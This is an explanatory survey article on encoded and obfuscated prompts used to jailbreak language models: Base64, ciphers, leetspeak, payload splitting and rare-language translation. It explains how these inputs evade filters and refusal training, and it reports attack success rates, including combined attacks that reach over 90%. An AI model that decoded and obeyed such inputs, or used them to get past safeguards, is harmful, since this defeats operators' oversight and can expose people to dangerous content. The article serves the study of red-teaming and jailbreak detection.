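# Encoded and obfuscated inputs in red-teaming and jailbreak detection of language models

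## Encoded prompts and the safeguards they meet

An encoded prompt is a request to a language model that the sender has rewritten using a rule the model can reverse. The rule may be a standard computer format such as Base64, a letter cipher, Morse code, or an alphabet the sender invented. Encoding is one kind of obfuscation, which is any rewriting that hides a request's meaning from a safeguard but not from the model. Misspelling a keyword or translating a request into a rare language is also obfuscation. Since the end of 2022, people have used obfuscation to get chatbots to answer questions that developers meant them to refuse, and testers use it to find the limits of the safeguards. It remains unsettled whether encoded inputs expose one systematic weakness or are a collection of tricks that developers can patch as they appear.

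### How a chatbot answers and refuses

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next, repeating that step to produce an answer. The pieces are called tokens, and a small program called the tokenizer splits every input into them before the network processes it. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini explains that common words have their own tokens, while longer words are split into a few. A string such as YnJlYWQ= is not a word, so it usually reaches the model as a few odd fragments.

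Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, which comes first and uses by far the most text, the model learns to predict the next token across a large part of what people have put on the internet. In a shorter, later stage, the developer fine-tunes the model on sample answers that people wrote and on people's judgements of which answers are better. The US standards institute NIST (2025), sketching how OpenAI trained its early model InstructGPT, describes the pretraining data as plentiful but low quality and the fine-tuning data as scarce but high quality. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is part of the later stage. Because of this training, ChatGPT said it could not give instructions when asked in spring 2023 how to pick a lock, an exchange Metz (2023) reported for Bloomberg.

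A model can also often carry out a new task from an instruction and perhaps a few worked examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers that training sets). Researchers call this in-context learning. It lets a user explain a private code at the start of a conversation and then write in it.

An operator can put guard classifiers around the model. These are separate models that read inputs, outputs, or both, and block what they classify as harmful. *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes three safeguards at OpenAI at the start of 2023: a filter on prompts, a filter on answers, and a model trained to give useless replies to malicious requests. Not every service has all three.

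A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse or set up filters to block. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, with its owner's interests in mind. Neither requires much access to the model. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave their simulated attackers only black-box access, which is all that encoding a prompt requires. The attackers could send messages and read replies, but could not see the weights or the training data, or change the operator's standing instructions.

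### Three ways to write "bread"

Base64 exists to carry arbitrary data through channels that accept only ordinary text. A computer stores each letter of "bread" as one byte, which is eight bits. Base64 takes three bytes at a time, 24 bits, and cuts them into four groups of six. Six bits can represent 64 values, and each value stands for one character: A to Z are 0 to 25, a to z are 26 to 51, the digits follow, and two symbols fill the last places. So every three bytes become four characters. (Wei and colleagues write that each byte becomes three characters, which is a slip.)

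| Letters | Bits, regrouped in sixes | Values | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, r, e | 011000 100111 001001 100101 | 24, 39, 9, 37 | Y n J l |
| a, d | 011000 010110 010000 | 24, 22, 16 | Y W Q = |

The second row has only two letters, or 16 bits, so the encoder adds two zeros to complete the third group and an equals sign to mark the missing fourth. The result is YnJlYWQ=.

ROT13 is a much simpler encoding that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, wrapping round at the end, so "bread" becomes "oernq". The alphabet has 26 letters, so a second pass restores the original. Leetspeak, long used on internet forums, replaces letters with digits that resemble them, so "bread" becomes "br34d".

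These encodings differ in which features of the original text they preserve. A person can read br34d at a glance, and three of its five characters are unchanged. In oernq every letter has changed, but the word's length and pattern remain. Base64 doesn't preserve even the boundaries between letters, since a single output character can hold bits from two letters.

### One request, sent twice

Suppose that the operator of a cooking chatbot has, for whatever reason, banned bread recipes, and a user asks "How do I bake bread?"

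When the question is in plain English, the input filter checks it first and is likely to catch it, because the question names the forbidden topic. The filter can still fail if its makers set the threshold too high or didn't anticipate questions about bread rolls. The question then reaches the model, whose refusal training should make it decline politely. If the model writes a recipe anyway, the output filter checks a text full of references to flour, yeast and oven temperatures. The recipe reaches the user only if all three safeguards miss content that is stated openly.

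Now the user sends the same question as SG93IGRvIEkgYmFrZSBicmVhZD8=. A keyword filter finds no words in it. Adding YnJlYWQ=, the Base64 encoding of "bread", to the filter's list would not help, because that string does not occur in the encoded question. Base64 encodes a message in groups of three bytes, starting from the beginning, and the b of "bread" is the last byte of its group here rather than the first, so the same letters become different characters. A guard classifier that is itself a language model may do better, but only if it can decode Base64, and operators tend to pick small, cheap models for this job because they must run them on every message.

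The prompt then reaches the model, whose behaviour is harder to predict than the filter's. The model may fail to decode the string and give an irrelevant reply, which complies with the ban only by accident. It may also decode the question and either refuse or answer it. Wei and colleagues attribute the last outcome to mismatched generalisation, meaning that the model's abilities extend to a kind of input that its refusal training does not cover.

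If the model answers an encoded prompt in English, an output filter can read the answer as easily as if the prompt had been in plain text. An attacker who expects an output filter therefore has a reason to request an encoded answer too. The Base64 attack that Wei and colleagues tested does this, and a filter that cannot read Base64 can then check the content of neither the prompt nor the reply. However, the model must also write correctly in the code, which is harder than reading it.

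### Role-play, suffixes and injection

Encoding changes how a request is written. Most other well-known jailbreaks keep the wording and change the context. In a role-play jailbreak, for example, the user asks the model to speak as a character who has no rules, or sets the request inside a novel. The forbidden topic stays readable, and the attack relies on the model's training to follow instructions.

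An optimised adversarial suffix is easy to confuse with an encoded prompt because it looks like gibberish. It is a string of tokens, found by computer search, that the attacker appends to a readable request. The talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* divides the method into an objective (what the attacker wants the model to say), a procedure for searching over tokens, and a way of transferring the result from open models, which the attacker can inspect, to closed ones such as ChatGPT. The suffix has no hidden sentence to decode. Anyone who knows the encoding rule can turn an encoded prompt back into English, and writing one requires no search.

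Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in its target. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) defines it as overriding the original instructions in a prompt with special user input. Getting a translation bot to write poetry is a prompt injection, even though the result is harmless. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instruction in a web page or document that the model will read on someone else's behalf. Some early papers call all of this jailbreaking.

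Attackers freely combine these methods with encoding. In a public prompt-injection competition run by Schulhoff and colleagues, one challenge put a backslash before every character the contestant typed, which broke English words into separate letters. Contestants got around this by writing in Chinese, where a single character carries much more meaning. Kang and colleagues describe a scam request that OpenAI's filters caught when it contained a misspelled keyword and when it was split into pieces for the model to reassemble, but missed when both methods were used. Wei and colleagues combined Base64 with two instructions, one dictating a cheerful opening to the reply and one forbidding the usual refusal phrases. The combination worked on 56% of their 32 test prompts against GPT-4, compared with 34% for Base64 with a request for an encoded reply. The success rate of an encoding on its own may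 therefore understate what an attacker can do with it.

### Counting successes

Percentages like these are attack success rates. For a set of N harmful test requests,

attack success rate = S / N × 100%,

where S is the number of requests for which the attack obtained a relevant, harmful answer. The arithmetic is trivial, and the difficulty lies in deciding what counts towards S and what counts towards N.

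A model that does not refuse an encoded prompt may have misread the code and answered some other question, so a non-refusal does not show that the attack worked. Wei and colleagues therefore labelled each reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer, or unclear. When prompts were encoded in ROT13, 16% of GPT-4's replies were on-topic and 62% were unclear, so a tester who counted every non-refusal as a success would have ranked ROT13 among the best attacks in the study. They did not grade the on-topic answers for accuracy, so even their stricter count is weak evidence of how useful the answers were.

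The choice of denominator can change the success rate just as much. Schulhoff and colleagues collected two sets of prompts from contestants, who in most challenges were trying to make a model output a harmless boast. About 83% of the formally submitted prompts worked (34,641 of 41,596), compared with under 8% of those tried in the practice area (43,295 of 560,161). The models and challenges were the same, but contestants submitted prompts they already knew worked. Both rates are also shares of prompts rather than of harmful requests, so they are not directly comparable with the rates in a jailbreak study.

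The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. If a tester allows k different attacks on each request and counts a success when any of them works, the rate can rise with k but not fall. If each try succeeded independently 10% of the time, twenty tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real attempts are not independent, but the rate still tends to rise with more tries, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of tries behind it.

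### First reports and first taxonomies

The idea of encoding prompts to get past safeguards is about as old as ChatGPT. *Classifying ChatGPT exploits* (midgleyc, 2022), a blog post from 14 December 2022, two weeks after the chatbot's release, listed Base64 and ROT13 under "input massaging", along with extra politeness and deliberate misspelling. The post called such inputs fragile and subject to a game of cat and mouse.

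On 3 March 2023, the AI researcher Jim Fan, posting as DrJimFan (2023), showed that a role-play preamble that Microsoft's Bing Chat had begun to reject worked again when he translated it into Mandarin. Spanish and French also worked, but Japanese consistently failed. Fan thought this would be easy to fix by translating everything into English before the filter runs. In a reply to the thread, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside showed Bing Chat solving a riddle that he had sent entirely in Base64. The riddle was harmless, so the example showed that Bing Chat could read Base64, not that Base64 could jailbreak it. Later that month, Alex Albert, a student who collected jailbreaks, told VentureBeat (*Hacker demonstrates security flaws in GPT-4 just one day after launch*) that fewer than a tenth of his older jailbreaks still worked on the new GPT-4, but that splitting adversarial prompts into pieces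 did work. The computer scientist Boaz Barak reported that one could jailbreak GPT-4 by talking to it in Morse code, and *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023), an early paper on ciphers, credits him for this. These are all single demonstrations, so they show that such methods could work but not how often they failed.

Kang and colleagues published the first measurements in February 2023, using categories borrowed from computer security. Malware writers disguise their code so that scanners looking for known patterns miss it, and the paper applied the term for this, obfuscation, to prompts. Its other categories were payload splitting, in which the model reassembles a request from harmless-looking parts, and virtualization, which is close to role-play. The obfuscation they tested was simple, consisting of typos and synonyms, such as "CVID" for COVID-19. They mention encoding only as a conjecture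 for later work. They report that obfuscation got past OpenAI's safeguards in all 25 of their scenarios, but the plain request had also got through in 13 of them, so only the other 12 are evidence that obfuscation helped. OpenAI then blocked many of the specific prompts, but modified versions still worked.

They also argued that input filters cannot catch every harmful prompt. The behaviour of a sufficiently complex program can be predicted only by running it, and a model that joins strings and follows branching instructions resembles a computer running a program. A filter therefore cannot always determine what a prompt will do without first running the model. This argument applies to the worst case and does not show that a filter must miss Base64, which a few lines of code can decode.

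In *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023) sorted jailbreaks by the level of language at which they operate. They called jailbreaks "orthographic" if they manipulate the script, encoding or representation of words, and included three kinds: Base64, leetspeak, and transliteration into a foreign script. They classed optimised suffixes as lexical and role-play as pragmatic, the level concerned with meaning in context. Their example of an orthographic attack is a request in leetspeak for an application to reveal its own instructions, which is also a prompt injection by other people's definitions.

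That scheme sorts attacks by their form. NIST, following Wei and colleagues, sorts them by presumed cause. It groups Base64, ROT13, Pig Latin, split-up words and translation into less common languages as inputs that a model can understand but that its safety training may not have covered. This treats encoded prompts as one weakness, while a list by form treats them as many and needs a new entry for each new trick. If the presumed cause is right, codes nobody has tried yet should work too. *Breaking to Build*, a threat survey from September 2025, still lists encoding, translation and payload splitting separately, and adds that attackers often combine them.

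## How language models come to read encoded text

Language models can often decode Base64 even though their developers never set out to teach them how. The way they do it matters for the dispute over whether encoded prompts are one weakness or many. If models could read only a few codes they had memorised, developers would need to cover only those, but if models had a general ability to decode, no short list of codes would be enough.

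A model can work out what an encoded string means in four ways. It may have memorised the encoding during pretraining, learn the rule from the prompt, work through the string in writing, or run a program that decodes it.

### What a tokenizer does to unusual text

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes. The method starts with a vocabulary of single bytes. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text, adds the merged pair as a new token, and repeats. To tokenize new text, the program splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order.

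A toy tokenizer that has learned only four merges (r+e, b+re, a+d and bre+ad) turns "bread" into a single token. None of these merges applies to the ROT13 version, "oernq", or the scrambled word "baerd", so each remains five tokens, and the Base64 version, "YnJlYWQ=", remains eight. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges and will merge some pairs and triples of characters in all of these strings, but the resulting tokens need not match the code's units. Base64, for example, encodes content in blocks of four characters, but a token can begin or end anywhere in a block.

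Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, measured the effect with GPT-4's tokenizer. English texts averaged 96 tokens in plain form and 238 in a Caesar cipher that moves each letter three places along the alphabet. The cipher doesn't change the number of characters, so the whole increase comes from the tokenizer splitting the text into smaller pieces. Some filters look for the resulting drop in characters per token. The same texts averaged 661 tokens in Morse code and 760 in Bacon's cipher, which writes every letter as a string of five As and Bs, but much of that increase comes from the encoded text being longer.

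Fragmentation makes reading harder but does not prevent it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token. Both models spelled more than 99% of them correctly, even though they receive tokens rather than letters. *Broken Tokens?* found that models can also process ordinary text that has been split in unusual ways, such as "cat" into "c" and "at".

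Scrambled words are harder. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) tested models on sentences with the letters of each word shuffled. GPT-4 reduced the edit distance, the number of single-character changes separating the scrambled sentence from the original, by 95%, while most other models struggled. English makes the task somewhat easier. Sperduti (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, points out that few English words become identical when the order of their inner letters is ignored, and that those that do, such as "form" and "from", tend to appear in very different contexts. Base64 has no such surface clues, so a model has to know the encoding rule.

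### Encodings memorised from the web

The blog post *LLMs Understand Base64* suggests that models learn how to decode Base64 because many web pages contain it, and a model that can decode it will predict the missing text on those pages better. A programming tutorial, for example, may print a sentence next to its encoding. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to follow instructions, so it answers a question in French instead of just translating it. The post suggests that the model may answer questions in Base64 for the same reason.

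If models learn to decode text from practice on web text, they should be more accurate on more common encodings. Shift ciphers are a good test because all 25 use the same procedure. McCoy and colleagues counted how often each shift appears in C4, a large collection of web text. Three stood out: 1, the natural first example in a tutorial; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 13 (ROT13), which forum users use to hide puzzle solutions. The researchers then told GPT-4 which shift was in use, showed it an example, and had it decode 100 sentences from a news site. It decoded 82% correctly at a shift of 1 and 76% at a shift of 3, but only 2% at a shift of 2, which a person who could undo the other two would probably manage easily. Accuracy was below 3% at every shift except the three common ones.

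GPT-4's performance doesn't perfectly match how common each shift is. ROT13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on the other two shifts. McCoy and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's training data had a different mix of documents from C4.

Their other main result concerns the hidden message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ROT13 sentences when the answer was ordinary English, but 13% when it was an unlikely jumble of words. For an encoded input x and a candidate message y, Bayes' rule gives

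P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) × P(y).

With a real cipher, P(x | y) is zero for every message except the right one, so how ordinary the message is should not matter. But a model's estimate of P(x | y) is imprecise, so several candidates keep some probability, and P(y) then favours the one that sounds most like normal text. The model's mistakes fit this account. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", a fluent sentence that matches the original's first four word lengths but has little else in common with it. The researchers do not claim that the network literally computes these two terms.

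Maskey and colleagues extended the comparison to other ciphers and later models, using 501 harmless texts per cipher and one example of each cipher in the prompt. Each score below is the share of texts that a model decoded without error.

| Cipher | Tokens relative to plain English | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar (shift of 3) | 2.48 | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| Atbash (alphabet reversed) | 2.44 | 90% | 17% | 88% |
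| Morse code | 6.90 | 95% | 86% | 88% |
| Bacon's cipher | 7.93 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Rail fence (letters rearranged across the message) | 2.28 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Vigenère (shift varies with a keyword) | 2.41 | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The models could read Morse code but not Bacon's cipher, although the two lengthen a text by similar amounts. The researchers attribute this to Morse being common on the web and Bacon's cipher being rare. That is plausible, but the test also capped each answer at 1,536 tokens, or about five tokens per letter for a 300-character text, which leaves little room to work through a cipher the model hasn't memorized.

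Exact scores also understate how much of a text a model can read. GPT-4o-mini decoded only 58% of the Caesar texts perfectly, but its answers were on average 93% similar to the originals, on a scale where a wild guess scores about 19%. In one near miss, it turned "patients with hypertension" into "patience with your expectations". The rest of that sentence, about monitoring blood pressure, had only one mistake, "your" for "their".

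Maskey and colleagues conclude from these results that models decode only the encodings that occur in their pretraining data. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, but their scores on harmless text match the earlier ones to two decimal places, so they add little independent support. The claim is roughly right for the models and short answers in these tests, but it is too strong as a general rule because models can also learn a code they have not seen before.

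### Rules learned from the prompt

The cleanest evidence for learning from the prompt comes from *ICL CIPHERS* (2025), which replaced tokens in a prompt's worked examples with other tokens. The substitution was reversible in one condition, so that a model could in principle recover the original text, and irreversible in the other. A model that ignored the garbled words and relied on the rest would do equally well in both. All six models did slightly better with the reversible substitution on all four datasets, and an analysis of the models' internal activity found signs of decoding.

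In *EsoLang-Bench*, by contrast, frontier models solved 85–95% of standard programming problems in ordinary languages but 0–11% in obscure ones, and worked examples in the prompt brought no significant improvement. *EsoLang-Bench* concludes that examples mostly activate what a model already knows. Some obscure programming languages are also hard to write in, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, the conclusion fits some of the cipher results. A single example raised GPT-4o's score on the Caesar cipher from 66% to 90%, but on Atbash only from 12% to 17%. If GPT-4o had learned the substitution from the example, its Atbash score should have risen about as much, since the Atbash rule is no more complicated. More likely, the example helped GPT-4o recognize the Caesar cipher, which it had already seen many times.

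*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models could infer a cipher's rule from examples alone. Each model received three pairs of plain and encoded text and had to decode a fourth text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging 45% across nine ciphers, and OpenAI's o1 reached 41%. Two versions of GPT-4o scored below 9%.

The researchers designed three of the nine ciphers themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly decoded 58% of the texts in one of these, which alters characters according to whether their codes are odd or even. Memorisation alone is unlikely to explain that result. OpenAI's o1 scored 50% on another custom cipher, but the researchers had based it on a puzzle the company published when it released o1, so the cipher may have been less novel than it looks.

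When Li and colleagues repeated the test and named the cipher, DeepSeek-R1 improved by 32 percentage points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 5. So R1 could often apply a rule it had failed to discover. An attacker who wants a model to read an invented alphabet can state the rule instead of making the model guess it.

Working out a cipher becomes very hard when the underlying language is also unknown. *Rashid* (2026) applied a letter substitution unknown to the model to text in several languages, then asked the model to identify the language, undo the cipher and translate the result. When the hidden language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, the model consistently guessed English. Even with word meanings and example sentences, its translations scored 36 on a measure of overlap with the correct text, against 61 for text without a cipher, and most of that score came from looking up words rather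 than decoding.

### Decoding in written steps

A model that hasn't memorized a code and can't decode it directly can work through it letter by letter, writing down each result. This is a form of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, studied it using seven-letter strings encoded with each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts. GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts when it had to answer directly, but averaged 32% when it wrote out the steps. It was nearly perfect when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers and kept the task otherwise the same.

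GPT-4 could therefore do the arithmetic, but it did not simply carry out the procedure when the symbols were letters. Its accuracy fell as the shift grew, as expected if each extra place counted added another chance of a slip. Accuracy recovered for shifts between 20 and 25, as though the model were counting forwards when that was shorter. It also jumped at ROT13, even though a shift of 13 requires the most counting when the model can go in either direction, so memorised knowledge was still helping. The plausibility of the answer helped too, with accuracy ranging from 26% to 70% depending on how likely the hidden string was.

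Small error rates add up over a long message. If a model gets each letter right with probability p, and errors are independent, it decodes n letters perfectly with probability pⁿ. At 99% per letter, it decodes a 100-letter message perfectly only 37% of the time. Real models can fix some errors from context when the text is predictable, but relying on context hurts accuracy when it isn't. Li and colleagues saw models substitute synonyms instead of decoding each character. When the researchers added noise to 40 especially predictable texts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 59% to 25%.

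Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of steps before they answer, depend less on familiarity with an encoding. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that an early version of o1 decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the message was an ordinary sentence. But it used far more tokens for the rarer shift, and was less accurate on it when messages were less predictable. Similarly, in the table above, o4-mini scored 88% on Atbash, compared with 17% for GPT-4o. To decode step by step, a model needs room to write and a rule it can state. The process is also slow and can still fail on longer texts. In *CipherBank*, o1 fell from 48% on texts of about 70 characters to 34% on texts of about 180.

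### Running a decoder

Many chatbots and agents can write and run code. Decoding Base64 takes a line or two, and the result is free of errors however long the message is. The model then only has to recognise the encoding, copy the string accurately and read the English output.

The benefit of writing code comes from running it. On 40 algorithmic tasks in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, executing code beat reasoning in prose by 31.6 percentage points, while an intermediate condition without execution gained 0.15 points, which is not a meaningful difference. A model that writes a correct decoder but has no tool to run it must still decode the text itself. A program also can't help much if the model doesn't know the encoding rule, because decoding then becomes codebreaking. Agents are improving at codebreaking too. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), five models found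 working attacks on 65% to 86% of the first tier of cryptographic tasks.

### How current models do

There is little doubt that language models can read standard encodings. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each recovered at least 86 of 87 messages in Base64 and at least 53 of 56 in hexadecimal. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, the programmer Al Sweigart (2026) describes sending several chatbots a friendly question in ROT13 in April 2026. Even the fast versions that do not reason at length could read it. The test used only one sentence, in the most familiar shift, so it provides little evidence about rarer shifts.

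Models still differ widely in how well they read messages with more than one layer of encoding. *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (2026) tested whether AI agents would decipher an instruction that needed two stages of decryption. GPT-6 Sol recovered it in 94% of cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 tried in 63% of cases and never succeeded. Recovery rates like these reflect both ability and inclination, because an agent that doesn't try to decipher a string counts the same as one that can't.

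Safeguards also interfere with measurement. Claude Opus 4.6 never answered Sweigart's harmless question because a safety filter paused the chat. *CryptanalysisBench* had to leave out GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 for a similar reason. A recent model may therefore score low on decoding because a safeguard blocked it, rather than because it couldn't read the text.

### Reading a code and thinking in it

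A model that reads an encoded question can decode it once and then reason in English. To reason in encoded text, the model must encode every intermediate step and decode its earlier steps before it can build on them.

The Bayesian argument also explains why encoding text is harder for a language model than decoding it. The correct output of decoding is ordinary English, which the model's training favours, while the correct output of encoding is a string the model has almost never seen. In 2023 tests by McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences from ROT13 but correctly encoded only 21% of such sentences.

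Encoded reasoning steps may also help a model less once it has written them. Prabhakar and colleagues found evidence that written reasoning works by producing words that make the right answer more probable as the next output. It could help even when the worked example in the prompt was invalid, provided the model's own steps had that effect. Words in a rare code are presumably weaker cues, since the model has seen few texts in which such strings lead up to an answer. The blog post *investigating encoded reasoning in llms* offers a further explanation as a best guess, which is that translating thoughts into an unusual form competes for computation with solving the problem. If so, an attacker who makes a model reason in an encoded form should expect worse answers.

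In Carlini's test *base64 qanda*, one wrong character can change the answer. The test asks, in Base64, for the year after George Washington's birth and requires the answer in Base64 as well. The correct answer, 1733, is encoded as MTczMw==. If a model writes 3 instead of z, its reply decodes to 1773. A model that encoded its answer correctly but had the wrong date could give the same reply.

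## Known encodings and what tests of them found

A fixed encoding is one whose rule anyone can look up, such as Base64 or Morse code. The model has probably seen it in pretraining, so a prompt can use it with little explanation. Testers usually try these encodings first, along with simple obfuscation such as translation. Different methods change the characters of a request, only the words most likely to cause a refusal, the language of the whole prompt, or the layout of the text.

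| Level | Method | What becomes of "bread" |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Morse code | `-... .-. . .- -..` |
| Characters | ASCII codes (the number a computer stores for each letter) | 98 114 101 97 100 |
| Words | Substitution | "umbrella", after a note that umbrella means bread |
| Words | Splitting | "br" and "ead", for the model to join |
| Whole prompt | Translation into Zulu | isinkwa |
| Layout | Reversal | daerb |
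| Layout | ASCII art | the letters drawn in symbols over several lines |

A request with every character changed contains no English for a safeguard to recognise, but the model has to decode all of it. If only one word is changed, both the model and the safeguard can still easily read the rest of the sentence.

### Base64 and other character codes

Wei and colleagues ran the best-known early test in 2023. They tried 30 methods, including a control that sent each request unchanged, on 32 harmful requests. Half of the requests came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half from Anthropic's red-teaming data, so the developers had had a chance to train against them. The table shows the share of answers that the researchers labeled on-topic by hand, for the control and the methods that rewrite text.

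| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Base64 request, plain answer | 9% | 0% |
| Plain request, Base64 answer | 6% | 3% |
| Base64 request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| ROT13 | 16% | 3% |
| Vowels removed | 16% | 6% |
| Leetspeak | 9% | 0% |
| Sensitive phrases split into pieces | 34% | 59% |
| Strongest combination of methods | 94% | 81% |

Encoding only the question was a weak attack even then. When the models could reply in English, GPT-4 refused 88% of the Base64 requests and Claude v1.3 refused 97%. The success rate on GPT-4 reached 34% only when the prompt also asked for a Base64 answer. That is 11 of 32 requests, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 52%.

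The attack that reached 94% adds limits on writing style and a web-page format to a combination of Base64, a dictated opening and a ban on refusal phrases. That smaller combination had reached 56% on GPT-4. Wei and colleagues also tested their three best attacks on 317 new requests, which GPT-4 had written and which both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused in plain form. The strongest combination worked on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude v1.3. Base64 alone was not among the top three, so it was not tested on the new requests.

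GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, was safer than GPT-4 against Base64 only because it mostly failed to decode it. When both the request and the reply were meant to be in Base64, it gave an on-topic answer to 3% of requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear. A popular role-play prompt with no encoding worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3.

### Ciphers with harmful examples

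*GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* introduced CipherChat, a procedure for testing many ciphers in the same way. The prompt gives the model the role of a cipher expert and tells it to converse in the cipher instead of translating. It then explains how the cipher works and gives three sample exchanges, written in the cipher, in which an assistant answers harmful questions. The tester adds the encoded request, and a small program decodes the reply.

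The researchers tested 199 requests from each of 11 domains of a Chinese safety benchmark, in Chinese and English. GPT-4 also judged whether answers were unsafe, and human checks in the crimes domain found that it was 96.3% accurate. In a sample from that domain, GPT-4 gave a natural and relevant reply to 94% of English requests in a Caesar cipher and 86% of those in Morse code, but only 24% of those in Atbash, which reverses the alphabet. GPT-3.5 gave no such replies in any of the three.

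With the full prompt and a Caesar cipher, 73.4% of GPT-4's answers in the crimes domain were unsafe. The same requests in plain English produced none. The researchers concluded that safety training in natural language does not carry over to ciphers, but the prompt adds much more than a cipher, and their own follow-up tests show how much the additions mattered. These are the shares of unsafe answers from GPT-4 to the English requests about crime:

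| Prompt | Morse | Caesar | ASCII codes | SelfCipher (no encoding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 55.3% | 73.4% | 68.3% | 70.9% |
| Instructions removed | 60.8% | 52.8% | 57.8% | 1.0% |
| Examples removed | few usable replies | few usable replies | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Harmless examples in place of harmful ones | 39.7% | 25.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

With ASCII codes, almost the whole effect depended on the harmful examples. But even with harmless examples, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 40% of requests in Morse code and 26% in the Caesar cipher. This is the study's best evidence that the encoding itself weakened refusals. When the researchers put three harmful examples before a request, all in plain English, only 1% of answers were unsafe, so harmful examples alone were not enough.

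SelfCipher, in the last column, tells the model that it is an expert in "Cipher Code" and then gives the examples and the request in ordinary English. Although nothing needs decoding, SelfCipher did about as well as the real ciphers. When the researchers replaced the words "Cipher Code" with "English", the rate fell from 70.9% to 1.0%.

They took this as a sign that language models have a secret cipher of their own, which the prompt brings out. A simpler explanation is that SelfCipher is a kind of role-play. Mentioning a code signals to the model that ordinary conversation has stopped, and the harmful examples show it how to continue. That would explain why the attack needs both parts. It would also mean that some of the real ciphers' success came from announcing a cipher, though not all of it, because Morse code worked slightly better without the instructions.

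Other models behaved differently under the same procedure. Claude 2, for example, gave valid replies to 96% of requests in ASCII codes, and none of them were unsafe. So at least one model could already read an encoding in 2023 and still refuse harmful requests, even with harmful examples in the prompt.

### Substituted and split words

In Wei and colleagues' version of payload splitting, GPT-4 picked out the phrases that a content filter would be likely to flag, and the attack split only those. Apart from the combinations, it was the most effective attack on Claude v1.3, with a 59% success rate. The model has much less to decode than with Base64, so it has fewer chances to misread the request.

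Substitution codes are also easier for a model to follow when they replace whole words, because the model can still use the sentence's grammar and only has to remember what a few words stand for. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* reports that randomly scrambled alphabets failed even with more than ten examples, but cites other work in which a code for whole words succeeded.

*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 attacks, including several of these methods, under the same conditions on eight models, using 160 questions from 16 categories of forbidden content. DrAttack, which breaks a question into fragments and replaces some words with synonyms, succeeded 62% of the time on average. Translation into Zulu averaged 28% and Base64 averaged 12%.

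With no attack, the models answered an average of 41% of the questions, because several categories, such as political campaigning and unlicensed professional advice, contain questions that most models answer freely. Base64 lowered that average because most of the eight models couldn't read it well. GPT-4 was the exception, answering 49% with Base64 and 38% without. DrAttack, which splits and rewords the request, worked on more models than Base64 did. It raised the rate to 79% on GPT-4 and also raised it on five other models, lowering it only on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

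### Translation into rare languages

A rare language disguises a request less artificially than a cipher does, and some people need it to ask ordinary questions. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tested whether GPT-4 also refused harmful requests in languages with little digital text. They used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public test set, into 12 languages, then translated GPT-4's replies back into English. Human annotators sorted the replies much as Wei and colleagues had.

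| Language | Harmful request answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |

An attacker who could try all four rare languages succeeded on 79% of the requests. The rate was 22% for four languages with a moderate amount of data (Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai and Hebrew) and 11% for four with a lot of data (Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi). Extra tries would raise the rate for any set of languages, but each group had four, so the number of tries doesn't explain the gap.

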